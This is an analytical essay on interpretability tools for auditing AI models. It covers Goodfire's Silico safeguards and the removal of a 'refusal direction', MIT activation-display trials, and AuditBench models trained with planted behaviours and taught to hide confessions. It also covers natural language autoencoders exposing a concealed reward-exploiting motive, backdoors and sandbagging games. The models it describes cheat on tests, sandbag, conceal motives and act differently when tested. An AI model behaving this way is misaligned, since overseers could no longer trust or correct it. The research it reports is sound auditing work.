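Goodfire applies its own guardrails to Silico, including AI models that review what users do and monitors that read activations. Balsam declined to describe them in full because that would make them easier to evade. Users who want to do cybersecurity work must talk to the company first. The rules also depend on model size. Goodfire doesn't mind if a user removes the "refusal direction", which makes a model decline harmful requests, from a small open model, but it would not allow the same change to a highly capable model with trillions of parameters.

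This rule is sensible because it is based on what a user gains beyond what is already available. A small model that never refuses adds little to the existing risk, while a very large one working as an agent with access to a computing cluster could do real damage. A public website could apply the same rule, but a company that knows its customers can more easily follow up on a suspicious project.

Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* also allow the company to capture data including prompts, the agent's actions and the tools it calls. Goodfire can suspend a customer whose use creates a security or legal risk for anyone else. Its general customer contract, the *Master Services Agreement*, likewise permits monitoring and allows suspension for illegal activity. Misuse on Silico is therefore more likely to be recorded and reviewed than misuse on a private copy of Neuronpedia. Goodfire has not published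 how often it has used these powers.

The same terms suit a company examining its own model better than an outsider examining someone else's. Customers may use Silico only for "internal business purposes" unless their order form says otherwise. They own the reports it produces, but an auditor who plans to publish would be wise to get written permission first. Goodfire may also use records of customers' work to improve and train the platform, provided it doesn't identify them or reveal their confidential information. An analyst investigating a company might hesitate to leave such records with a vendor that also serves that company.

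Silico also does not remove the access barrier, because it works on models that the customer supplies or connects. A regulator could pay for a seat and still be unable to examine a closed chatbot. Selling the tool to developers may get more problems fixed than a public page does, since developers can correct what they find. But developers also choose what to test and what to publish, so the public gets better models at most, and no independent check on the developers' claims.

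Goodfire's commercial ties add to this concern. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. It also reports that Anthropic backs Goodfire. Goodfire has since become one of OpenAI's outside assessors. A company with financial links to the largest developers therefore decides who may use one of the most capable tools for examining models, though none of this shows that Goodfire has hidden a finding or turned away a critic.

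In June 2026, another company, Guide Labs, released Clarity, which lets users adjust the concepts behind an output. Users could therefore still control concepts directly after Goodfire withdrew its demo. Users of these products still depend on the owners to keep them running.

### What stays public

When Goodfire closed its demo, visitors lost the hosted model, the suggested features and the sliders. Readers also lost the easiest way to check any published finding that came from the demo.

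Much of the underlying material is still available. Meta's model is open-weight, and Goodfire's 2024 post gives the layer, the training data and the method. A specialist could train a similar SAE, although its features would not match the originals one for one. Specialists can also use the SAEs that Goodfire released for Llama 3.3 70B and for the image model without training their own. Goodfire still publishes research, including a paper on using a model's activations to detect when it is cheating on a task.

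Withdrawing the page therefore most affected people who can't program. A programmer can rebuild most of it without Goodfire's filters, whether to audit a model or to misuse it. A journalist who can't code has to find another host, such as Neuronpedia, or someone willing to write the code.

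## The MIT trials of activation displays with untrained users

Finding another host for the sliders doesn't guarantee that a journalist will learn something true from them. Studies of such interfaces often can't show whether beginners would, because they recruit people who already know the field. *ConceptViz* (2025), for example, tested a feature browser on 12 computer science students who had all taken part in language-model research. Two experiments at the MIT Media Lab recruited members of the public instead, using interfaces that displayed activations but had no sliders.

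*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) asked people to design a chatbot for emotional support. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) asked people to predict and then rate the behaviour of a ready-made chatbot.

### How the displays score a trait

Both displays scored a model on traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. The researchers chose each trait first and then looked for its direction in the activations, whereas an SAE finds directions that someone must label afterwards.

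For sycophancy, an AI model wrote five pairs of system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. One prompt in each pair called for sycophancy and the other for honesty. The chatbot's model then answered 40 questions under each of the ten prompts, and another AI model discarded replies that didn't show the intended trait. The trait vector v is the average activation over the remaining sycophantic replies minus the average over the honest ones. It includes every consistent difference between the two sets, so if the sycophantic replies were also more enthusiastic, v partly measures enthusiasm.

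To score a conversation, the 2026 version takes the activation a at the last token of the user's message, just before the model replies, and calculates:

s = a·v / ‖v‖²

Here a·v is the same sum of products that measures a feature's strength, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in v. If v = (0, 3, 4) and a = (2, 1, 3), then a·v = 15, ‖v‖² = 25 and s = 0.6. Adding v to an activation raises s by 1, so one unit of s equals the gap between the average sycophantic reply and the average honest one. The software then divides each score by the most extreme value the trait reached in simulated conversations, which puts all the traits on a scale from −1 to 1. The 2025 version applied nearly the same calculation to the system prompt alone.

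Participants saw the scores as a circular chart with a wedge for each trait. Longer wedges meant higher scores, and the wedges were green for desirable traits and red for potentially harmful ones.

### The first trial: designing a chatbot

Karny and colleagues recruited 80 US adults through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each participant wrote a system prompt for a companion chatbot that would support people through difficult times, and predicted how strongly the chatbot would show each trait. Then 42 of them saw the chart, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to talk with their chatbot and could revise the prompt at any point.

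The predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. People expected their chatbots to be less sycophantic and more empathetic, encouraging, honest and factual than the scores indicated. They made these predictions before the chart appeared, so the result doesn't show whether the chart helps.

The scores also measured the traits imperfectly. When the researchers had an AI model write system prompts at five strengths of each trait, the intended strength explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five traits, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. Karny and colleagues also acknowledge that the coarse rating scale may have made the predictions look more extreme than participants intended. The predictions still rose and fell with the scores on all 15 traits, so participants had a rough idea of what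 their prompts would do but misjudged the size of the effect.

The chart made no measurable difference to what people built. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, against 1.58 in the control group, and sent about as many messages (8.2 against 9.1). The two groups' final chatbots scored similarly on every trait. People who saw the chart were no more satisfied with the result and no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. The trial couldn't test whether the chart made their predictions more accurate, because participants predicted the traits only once, before they saw it.

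People liked the chart anyway, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. They also reported more trust in their chatbot at the end than the control group did (5.60 against 5.13, p = .042). The evidence is weak, however, for Karny and colleagues' conclusion that the chart raised trust. Final trust was the only one of ten survey comparisons to reach significance. The group that saw the chart had reported slightly more trust beforehand, and the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437).

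In MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn takes the lack of design changes to mean that "transparency alone is not enough". The paper suggests that the task may have been too easy, since most reasonable prompts produce an acceptable support chatbot, and that one session may be too short to learn how to use the chart. One participant did get a useful warning from the chart. They had asked for truth and honesty, saw that these had low priority on the chart, and then received false information from the chatbot.

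### The second trial: predicting and rating behaviour

The second trial had 246 participants and used a slightly larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its display covered six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. Every participant completed two sessions, one with an ordinary assistant and one with a bold, opinionated character willing to role-play. In each session they read the system prompt, predicted the traits, chatted for ten minutes and rated how the chatbot had behaved.

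Participants saw no scores in the first session. For the second session, Karny and colleagues randomly assigned 81 people to see definitions only, 85 to see a static chart calculated from the system prompt, and 80 to see a chart that updated after every message. The updating chart also showed how a chosen trait had changed over the conversation and highlighted the trait that had just changed the most.

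The main measure was calibration error, the typical distance between a participant's six ratings and the model's six scores:

error = √[ (1/6) × Σ (rating − score)² ]

Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so someone who misses five traits by 0.2 and the sixth by 1.4 has the same error, 0.6, as someone who misses all six by 0.6.

The researchers compared predictions with the scores at the start of the conversation. They compared final ratings with the scores at the start, the scores at the last message, and the average over the conversation. They treated the comparison with the average as the main test because they had asked people to judge the whole conversation. The table shows the differences in error as d, the gap between group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Negative values mean a smaller error.

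| Comparison | Either display against none | Updating against static |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with starting scores | −0.49 (p < .001) | not reported |
| Final rating with starting scores | −0.34 (p = .013) | no significant difference |
| Final rating with last scores | −0.35 (p = .009) | no significant difference |
| Final rating with average scores | −0.36 (p = .008) | −0.32 (p = .037) |

These effects are modest. If errors follow a bell curve, a d of −0.36 means that a randomly chosen person with a display has a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time. On the main measure, the benefit was concentrated among people who chatted with the role-playing character, whose behaviour was harder to predict. The trial tested the updating display's changing chart, plot and highlights together, so it can't show which helped most. People with the updating display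 said they looked at it more often and relied on it more for their ratings, but found it less clear than the static one.

Over the study, the control group's confidence in their own predictions rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, and their trust in the chatbot rose by 0.27. The groups with displays showed neither increase. Karny and colleagues suggest that the displays temper overconfidence. This is plausible, but they report a significant change in one group and none in the others, and don't report a direct test of the difference between them.

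### Understanding the model or reading the chart

The display groups had an obvious advantage because the researchers marked their ratings against the same numbers the display had shown them. This matters most for the largest effect in the table, which was on predictions. People with a display had the chart of starting scores beside the form when they made their predictions, so they could copy the answers. Karny and colleagues accept that the prediction task mainly tests whether people can read the chart.

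They reject chart reading as an explanation for the final ratings, because all groups spent equal time on the task and judging a whole conversation meant combining many readings, which no single chart could supply. One of the null results supports them. The last chart in the updating condition showed the scores at the last message, so people who copied it should have matched those scores much better than people with the static chart, but the difference was not significant. However, participants could also click on a trait, see its whole history plotted and estimate the average by eye, which takes some effort but is still chart reading.

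A more serious problem is that the reply depends on the scores being right about the chatbot. In one session with the updating display, a participant asked for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator. The participant ignored the display, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the maximum empathy rating of 1. The model's empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so Karny and colleagues counted the rating as a very large error. But they also describe the chatbot's answers as supportive on the surface, so a person looking for kind answers may have judged them correctly.

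The first session raises the same doubt. With no display, participants' error for the assistant rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.64 after it, and their error for the role-playing character rose from 0.63 to 0.69. The paper presents this as evidence that people can't judge a model from its replies. It could also mean that the scores measure something other than what the replies show.

Karny and colleagues offer much better validation than the first trial had. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 100 system prompts for each trait, at ten levels of strength, and the intended level explained at least 90% of the variation in the scores for all six traits. Three people, one of them an author, then rated a sample of 60 prompts on a ten-point scale and came within about one point of the intended level on average. However, half of the test questions came from the set used to build the vectors, and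 the researchers chose the layer that fitted best. The human raters also judged the prompts rather than the model's replies.

A further check used simulated messages meant to bring out each trait. All the scores moved in the right direction, but by very different amounts. Messages inviting empathy raised the assistant's empathy score by 0.66, while messages inviting sycophancy raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages produced little flattery, or the score barely reflected the flattery they did produce. A journalist checking whether a model flatters people would need to know which explanation is correct.

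Independent readers could settle much of this by rating the participants' conversations without seeing any scores. If the display groups' ratings were closer to the readers' than the control group's were, people would have learned something about behaviour from the displays. Karny and colleagues might object that activations are useful because they can reveal a tendency that the text hides. That may be true, but the trial didn't test it. Supporting evidence could include a low empathy score predicting cold replies later in the conversation.

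### When users can intervene

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, an earlier Harvard prototype that lets people test cause and effect as well as read scores. TalkTuner shows what a Llama 2 chatbot has inferred about its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The user can override any of these inferences, and the software steers the model's activations to match.

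Nineteen people used the tool to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Nearly half found biased responses. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day trip. Chen and colleagues, who developed the tool, had not anticipated this. Three participants noticed more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

Such results are leads for an auditor to follow up, because a single changed answer may be chance, and steering may push the model further towards a stereotype than any real user's messages would. To confirm the itinerary result, an auditor could run many ordinary conversations in which the user mentions having little money and compare the lengths of the trips. The participants were also not typical of the public, since nine had doctorates and most came from science or technology.

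*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026) gave people with no formal AI background a more demanding tool. The tool displays a 70-billion-parameter model's activations as a grid of words, and users can drag a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's. For instance, moving the right cell from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum changes the model's answer from Rome to Paris. Of 32 people who used PatchLens, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 who used a popular teaching site. Many of them reused a question format from the tutorial with new content, which suggests that good examples could help beginners start an audit.

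But they didn't demonstrably learn more. They answered an average of 7.4 of 13 questions correctly, compared with 8.7 for people who used the teaching site, a difference that could be chance. They also rated their understanding higher than their accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine for the other group. In an earlier workshop, 13 philosophy graduate students used a related technique through a coding notebook, and nine of the ten who finished found signs of interesting behaviour. Designing the experiment was harder for them than running the technique, and they struggled to go further. One was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions".

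*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) compared steering with sliders to prompting in a trial where 16 people revised short texts both ways. For each task, DimSteer generates 30 versions of the text, finds up to three directions along which their activations vary most, and has an AI model label each one, for example "Formality" or "Urgency". All 16 participants found the sliders less mentally demanding, though they felt equally successful with both methods. The average task took 3.2 minutes with sliders and 5.7 with prompting.

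Nine participants felt more in control with sliders and seven with prompts, and they split eight to eight on which they would choose for their own writing. They were lukewarm on whether a slider changed only what its label described (a median of 4.5 out of 7), and 13 checked the effects in a view that highlighted changes to the text. The comparison was limited because participants couldn't use prompts alongside the sliders, and all of them had prompted AI tools before.

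The most interesting result for an auditor is that 15 of the 16 participants said they wouldn't have thought to ask for the changes the sliders offered. A tool that suggests directions might help someone who doesn't know what to look for. But DimSteer's method favours common variation. If a model misbehaves in 1% of its replies, there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 samples will show it. Mallavarapu and Gu also warn that easier control over style could help people write deceptive or impersonating text, though they did not test this.

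### From one's own chat to an audit

People could use help noticing when a chatbot flatters them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solving problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot mostly didn't notice its sycophancy, and some blamed their own questions for its poor answers. A display that prompts users to doubt the chatbot's praise could be useful even if its scores were only roughly right.

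The second MIT trial told participants which six traits to watch and gave them a number for each. An analyst who suspects that a company has misdescribed its chatbot may not know what fault to look for, and a display of six chosen traits would not reveal that the model secretly favoured one company's products. The analyst would also need to test the model across many conversations and establish what causes the fault. Neither MIT trial asked participants to do any of this, so the results support using such displays to warn ordinary users more than to audit models.

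An activation display can also give users false reassurance. Ten of TalkTuner's 19 users linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had guessed their characteristics, but a chatbot can guess a user's age correctly and still give bad advice. TalkTuner's guesses were less accurate for women than for men (59% against 70% over all turns), which made the display less reliable for women. Its controls partly offset the risk of false reassurance, because users who discovered stereotyped answers often trusted the chatbot less.

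Higher trust is a poor sign that a display works. *Neural Transparency* treats higher trust as a benefit, although the participants who reported it were no more confident about predicting their chatbots' behavior. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that people trusted an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, more than one designed to be objective. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior, and cites research in which explanations made people rely more on AI advice without improving their decisions. Neither MIT trial measured whether participants followed a chatbot's advice more readily after seeing its scores.

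The risk grows when the company that sells the chatbot also runs the display. Karny and colleagues warn that a provider could lower the sycophancy reading slightly to make its product look safer. Neither the user nor the analyst could tell, because recalculating the score requires the model's activations.

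## Tests of whether seeing inside a model helps auditors

The MIT trials had no independent record of how the chatbots behaved, so they couldn't show whether people with a display judged the chatbots correctly. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to misbehave in a known way, giving it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and counting how often they find it. Repeating the test with different tools shows how much each tool helps.

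Most of the auditors in these tests are investigator agents, which are AI systems that use a set of tools to audit another model on their own. Researchers can restart an agent and repeat a test as often as they like, which they can't do with people, who learn the answer the first time. However, results from agents may not carry over to a journalist or an analyst with the same tools.

### AuditBench

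In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Half of the copies learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned theirs from 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaved that way.

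Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to confess. For half of the models, they used transcripts with the confessions edited out. For the rest, they also penalised the original confessions, which made the models harder to audit. Each behaviour appears in four versions, for a total of 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always write the target's system prompt and talk to the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the run succeeded if any was correct. This scoring was generous, because a real auditor can't make ten accusations on the chance that one is true. The auditor investigated each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of more than 11,600 runs.

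Three of the tools were black-box ways of prompting that an ordinary chat page doesn't offer. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, the auditor drops the chat format and has the model continue plain text.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success over all models |
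|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The prompting techniques were useless until a second AI model took over writing the prompts. In the "generated prompts" versions, that model wrote a varied batch of inputs, ran them all on the target and returned the results together. An analyst could do the same with a closed chatbot only if the company's API allowed these kinds of prompts. The company's website would allow only ordinary chat.

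### What the white-box tools added

The agent also tried five white-box tools: two forms of steering, the SAE that Goodfire had released for Llama 3.3 70B, the logit lens, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation.

These tools helped on one class of models, those that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On these models, average success rose from 40.2% with ordinary chat to 46.9% across the five tools. Honesty steering scored about 11 points below ordinary chat, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. The activation oracle and a steering direction derived from confessions did best, while SAEs and the logit lens added little on any class.

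The success rate was about 34% with or without white-box tools on models that had learned from conversations and had the milder training. The tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points for these models.

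These differences matter because nobody knows which class most resembles a flawed commercial model. A model trained on documents describing its own fault may reproduce traces of them, which would explain why text completion works so well on it. A fault that arises by accident would usually not come from such documents. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make even their harder models easier to audit than real ones.

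In one example, an SAE helped the agent find a planted behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. With ordinary chat, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and found the bias in 8 runs. This is a sensible use of a reading interface, because the features suggested a question and the model's answers then tested it. However, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. The researchers had also used this model when tuning their tools, so the result may overstate the SAE's usefulness.

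None of the white-box tools helped find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. User sampling did, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

### The tool-to-agent gap

A tool can produce informative output and still not help the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three causes.

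One problem is that agents neglect their tools or use them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents that could prefill the model's response often supplied opening words that the model would probably have chosen anyway, which revealed nothing new.

Tools can also distract the agents. Honesty steering adds a direction meant to make the model more candid, but the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents pursued these false leads. Petri's transcripts were distracting too, though less so. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They were better at finding a model that agreed with users' mistakes (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but worse at finding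 one that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60).

The remaining cause is that agents can fail to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The SAE picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong clue. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not look for that form of cheating.

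Beginners may well have the same difficulties. The philosophy students seem to have been stuck at this last step, since they found interesting behaviour with a related technique but didn't know how to draw firm conclusions from it. Honesty steering is also similar to what a slider on a public page does, and users would be tempted to publish a confession that a slider produced. The success of generated prompts may be the most useful result for designers of no-code tools, because a button that runs fifty varied questions could help a beginner more than another display of features.

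### How a natural language autoencoder works

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are meant to help auditors get from evidence to a hypothesis by giving them sentences instead of lists of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of a model. The first, the target, stays unchanged and supplies an activation h from one of its layers.

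The second copy is the verbalizer. Its prompt is a request to describe an activation, and the software inserts h where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs. The third copy, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that produced h. It takes only this text as input and produces a new list of numbers, ĥ. The closer ĥ is to h, the better the pair has performed.

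An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin by giving Claude Opus 4.5 many passages of text and asking what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

Next, in reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation and becomes more likely to write the kind that led to an accurate reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing, which helps keep the text readable.

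The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the average squared error is 0.15, then FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. FVE is 0 if the reconstruction is always h̄, and 1 if it is perfect. Anthropic's NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the guesses, and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

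The reconstructor can recover an activation from a text only if the text carries information about that activation, which is the argument for trusting the explanations. But the training objective doesn't reward truth. A false statement scores as well as a true one if the reconstructor can get the same information from it.

### Finding a hidden motive

NLAs have helped Anthropic trace a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. So the researchers looked for training examples in which the question had been translated but the answer had not, and found some.

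They also used NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a test, which matters to auditors because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. According to Anthropic, the explanations showed such signs on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Making test questions more realistic generally lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust such comparisons more than the exact percentages.

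The controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The model was trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 things that reward models supposedly overrate, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models, rather than just notice the habits.

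Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time, while agents with other tools won less than 3%. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and applied the NLA to the reply. Some of the explanations described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive behind it. In earlier work, agents with SAEs won only when the SAEs had been trained on the invented documents, which suggests that the agents used them mainly to search those documents.

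The NLA is an improvement, but most investigations still failed. If each run has a 13% chance of success, ten independent runs have about a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report. The auditor would then have to work out which of the ten to believe. The NLA helped the agents explain odd habits they had already noticed, but it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

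Two details of the set-up favoured the NLA. It began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held what the model had learned from the invented documents, although anyone auditing an open-weight model could start the same way. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

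Agents that could search the documents from the model's first stage of training did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help. They often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. Access to training documents is a form of outside-the-box access, which no public website can provide for a closed model.

### Invented details and false explanations

NLAs often invent details. For a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, one explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that wasn't in the text. When the researchers checked the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims against the source passages, they found support for 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named people and things, and 24% of those about other details. They advise reading the explanations for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several neighbouring words.

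A visitor to the NLA demo on Neuronpedia can catch a false quotation by rereading the prompt, but has no similar way to check claims about the model's reasoning, which are the claims an auditor most wants to use. The controlled test avoids this problem because the motive was known, but it covers only one model and one motive.

A later robustness study raises a more serious doubt. Researchers trained two NLAs on a small Qwen model, one starting from Claude's honest guesses about what the model was attending to and the other from guesses Claude was told to make false. After reinforcement learning, their FVE scores were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68. But a different AI model judged only 0.7% of the second NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the first's. The first NLA's figure had itself fallen from 21% during training.

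A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is true. The false explanations may have scored well because they quoted the final word of the passage correctly, or because they were wrong in consistent ways that the reconstructor could learn to decode. The study used a small, older model and much less training text than Anthropic had used for the same model. Even its normal NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. More encouragingly, when Claude worked a love of Carthage into its starting guesses, reinforcement learning removed almost all of it, so irrelevant bias in those guesses may not last.

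The computing power an NLA needs limits who can train one and how much text it can cover. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The finished NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so using it on every word becomes impractical once a transcript exceeds about 10,000 tokens. An auditor with a longer transcript has to choose which parts to examine and may miss an important passage.

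### Auditing with neurons

An auditor could use a model's own neurons instead of training an NLA or an SAE. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse as SAE features, which suggested this was feasible. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried it on open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original to look for what fine-tuning had added. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Steering with neurons also worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

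The method suits outsiders auditing open models because it needs no labelled examples or separate training. But it requires the original model for comparison, which a company selling a closed chatbot is unlikely to supply. It is also better suited to faults added by fine-tuning than to faults already in the original.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap argue that neurons have a reputation for mixing unrelated concepts largely because people look at what activates a neuron and neglect what it contributes. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron in a Llama model contributes the name "John" both in a question about who wrote a book of the Bible and in one about password-cracking software. An automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't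 mention "John", so a user searching the labels for that name wouldn't find it.

Even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged, and the largest needs about 286,000. Comparing two models narrows the search, but a person or an agent still has to interpret the neurons that changed.

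### Agents that do the research unaided

*SAEScientist-Bench* tested agents on a smaller part of an auditor's job, finding features. Tan and colleagues ran ten agents on 20 concepts. The best, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, while features chosen by experts scored 85.6. The agents fell short particularly at steering.

Some AI models designed excellent experiments. While looking for a feature that represents cats, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that was active on sentences about the animal. The model then tried the phrases "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The candidate was active on those too, so the model concluded that it was detecting the letters "cat". A beginner reading the feature's label might not have thought of this check.

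But agents also misread their own results. When asked for a feature that represents Portuguese, the same model wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then chose a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Steering with that feature produced no Portuguese. More searching didn't reliably help, since Kimi K3 came first even though it went back for new candidates less often than most agents.

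Unlike these agents, auditors usually don't know what they are looking for. That knowledge mattered in *Ghost Hunt*, where Harabor, Ye and colleagues used steering to try to switch off backdoors in 16 models. Backdoors are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Steering with a direction built from general questions worked no better than steering with random ones. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but an auditor would already need to know the trigger to build it.

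### Human auditors and false alarms

Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in earlier games, three of four human teams found the planted motive in the model that Anthropic later used to test NLAs. That success rate is much higher than the agents' 12% to 15%, but success in those games depended on access to the training data.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game that tested whether specialists could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true capabilities during tests. The auditors had 160 person-hours to examine five models, two of which were sandbagging. They classified one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly classifying the other three as sandbagging. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for tossing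 a coin for each model.

In the game run by Taylor and colleagues, an opposing team built the deceptive models. The game had only one team of auditors and five models, so it can't establish how often detection fails in general. It is most useful because three of the models were innocent, which let it test for false alarms. The auditors' readings of the models' activations correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms, and the auditors couldn't easily tell which readings to trust. AuditBench and the NLA test used only models with planted faults, so neither measured how often an agent would accuse a sound model. For a journalist who publishes findings, that rate matters as much as the number of faults found.

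The strong results for black-box tools may also not last. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models do more of their reasoning internally, their outputs will reveal less, and white-box tools could become more valuable, even though they did relatively poorly on a Llama model from 2024.

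### What agents leave for the graphical interface

If an agent can search for features, write prompts and run experiments, an auditor may have little reason to move sliders. The journalist could describe a suspicion in plain language and wait for a report, as customers of Goodfire's Silico already can. The agents are also likely to improve. AuditBench used a small model that is now well behind the best, and in SAEScientist-Bench, agents with greater general ability tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.8).

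The person who commissioned the report would still have to decide whether to believe it, and a graphical display could help more with this than with the search. The Portuguese mistake took no expertise to spot, since anyone who saw the two numbers side by side would have known that the feature was wrong. A page that showed the agent's evidence this way, with a button to repeat the test on new sentences, would let a novice catch some errors without learning to program. A mistaken explanation of the model's motive would be harder to catch, because there may be no simple number to compare it with.

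None of these experiments tested novices, with or without a graphical tool. Someone could run that test now, because the AuditBench models are public. One group of journalists could audit the models by chat alone, another with a feature browser, and a third with an agent and a display of its evidence. Including some models with no planted fault would show whether the tools helped people find real problems or only made them more willing to report problems.

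## Deepfake generators and uncensored chat models

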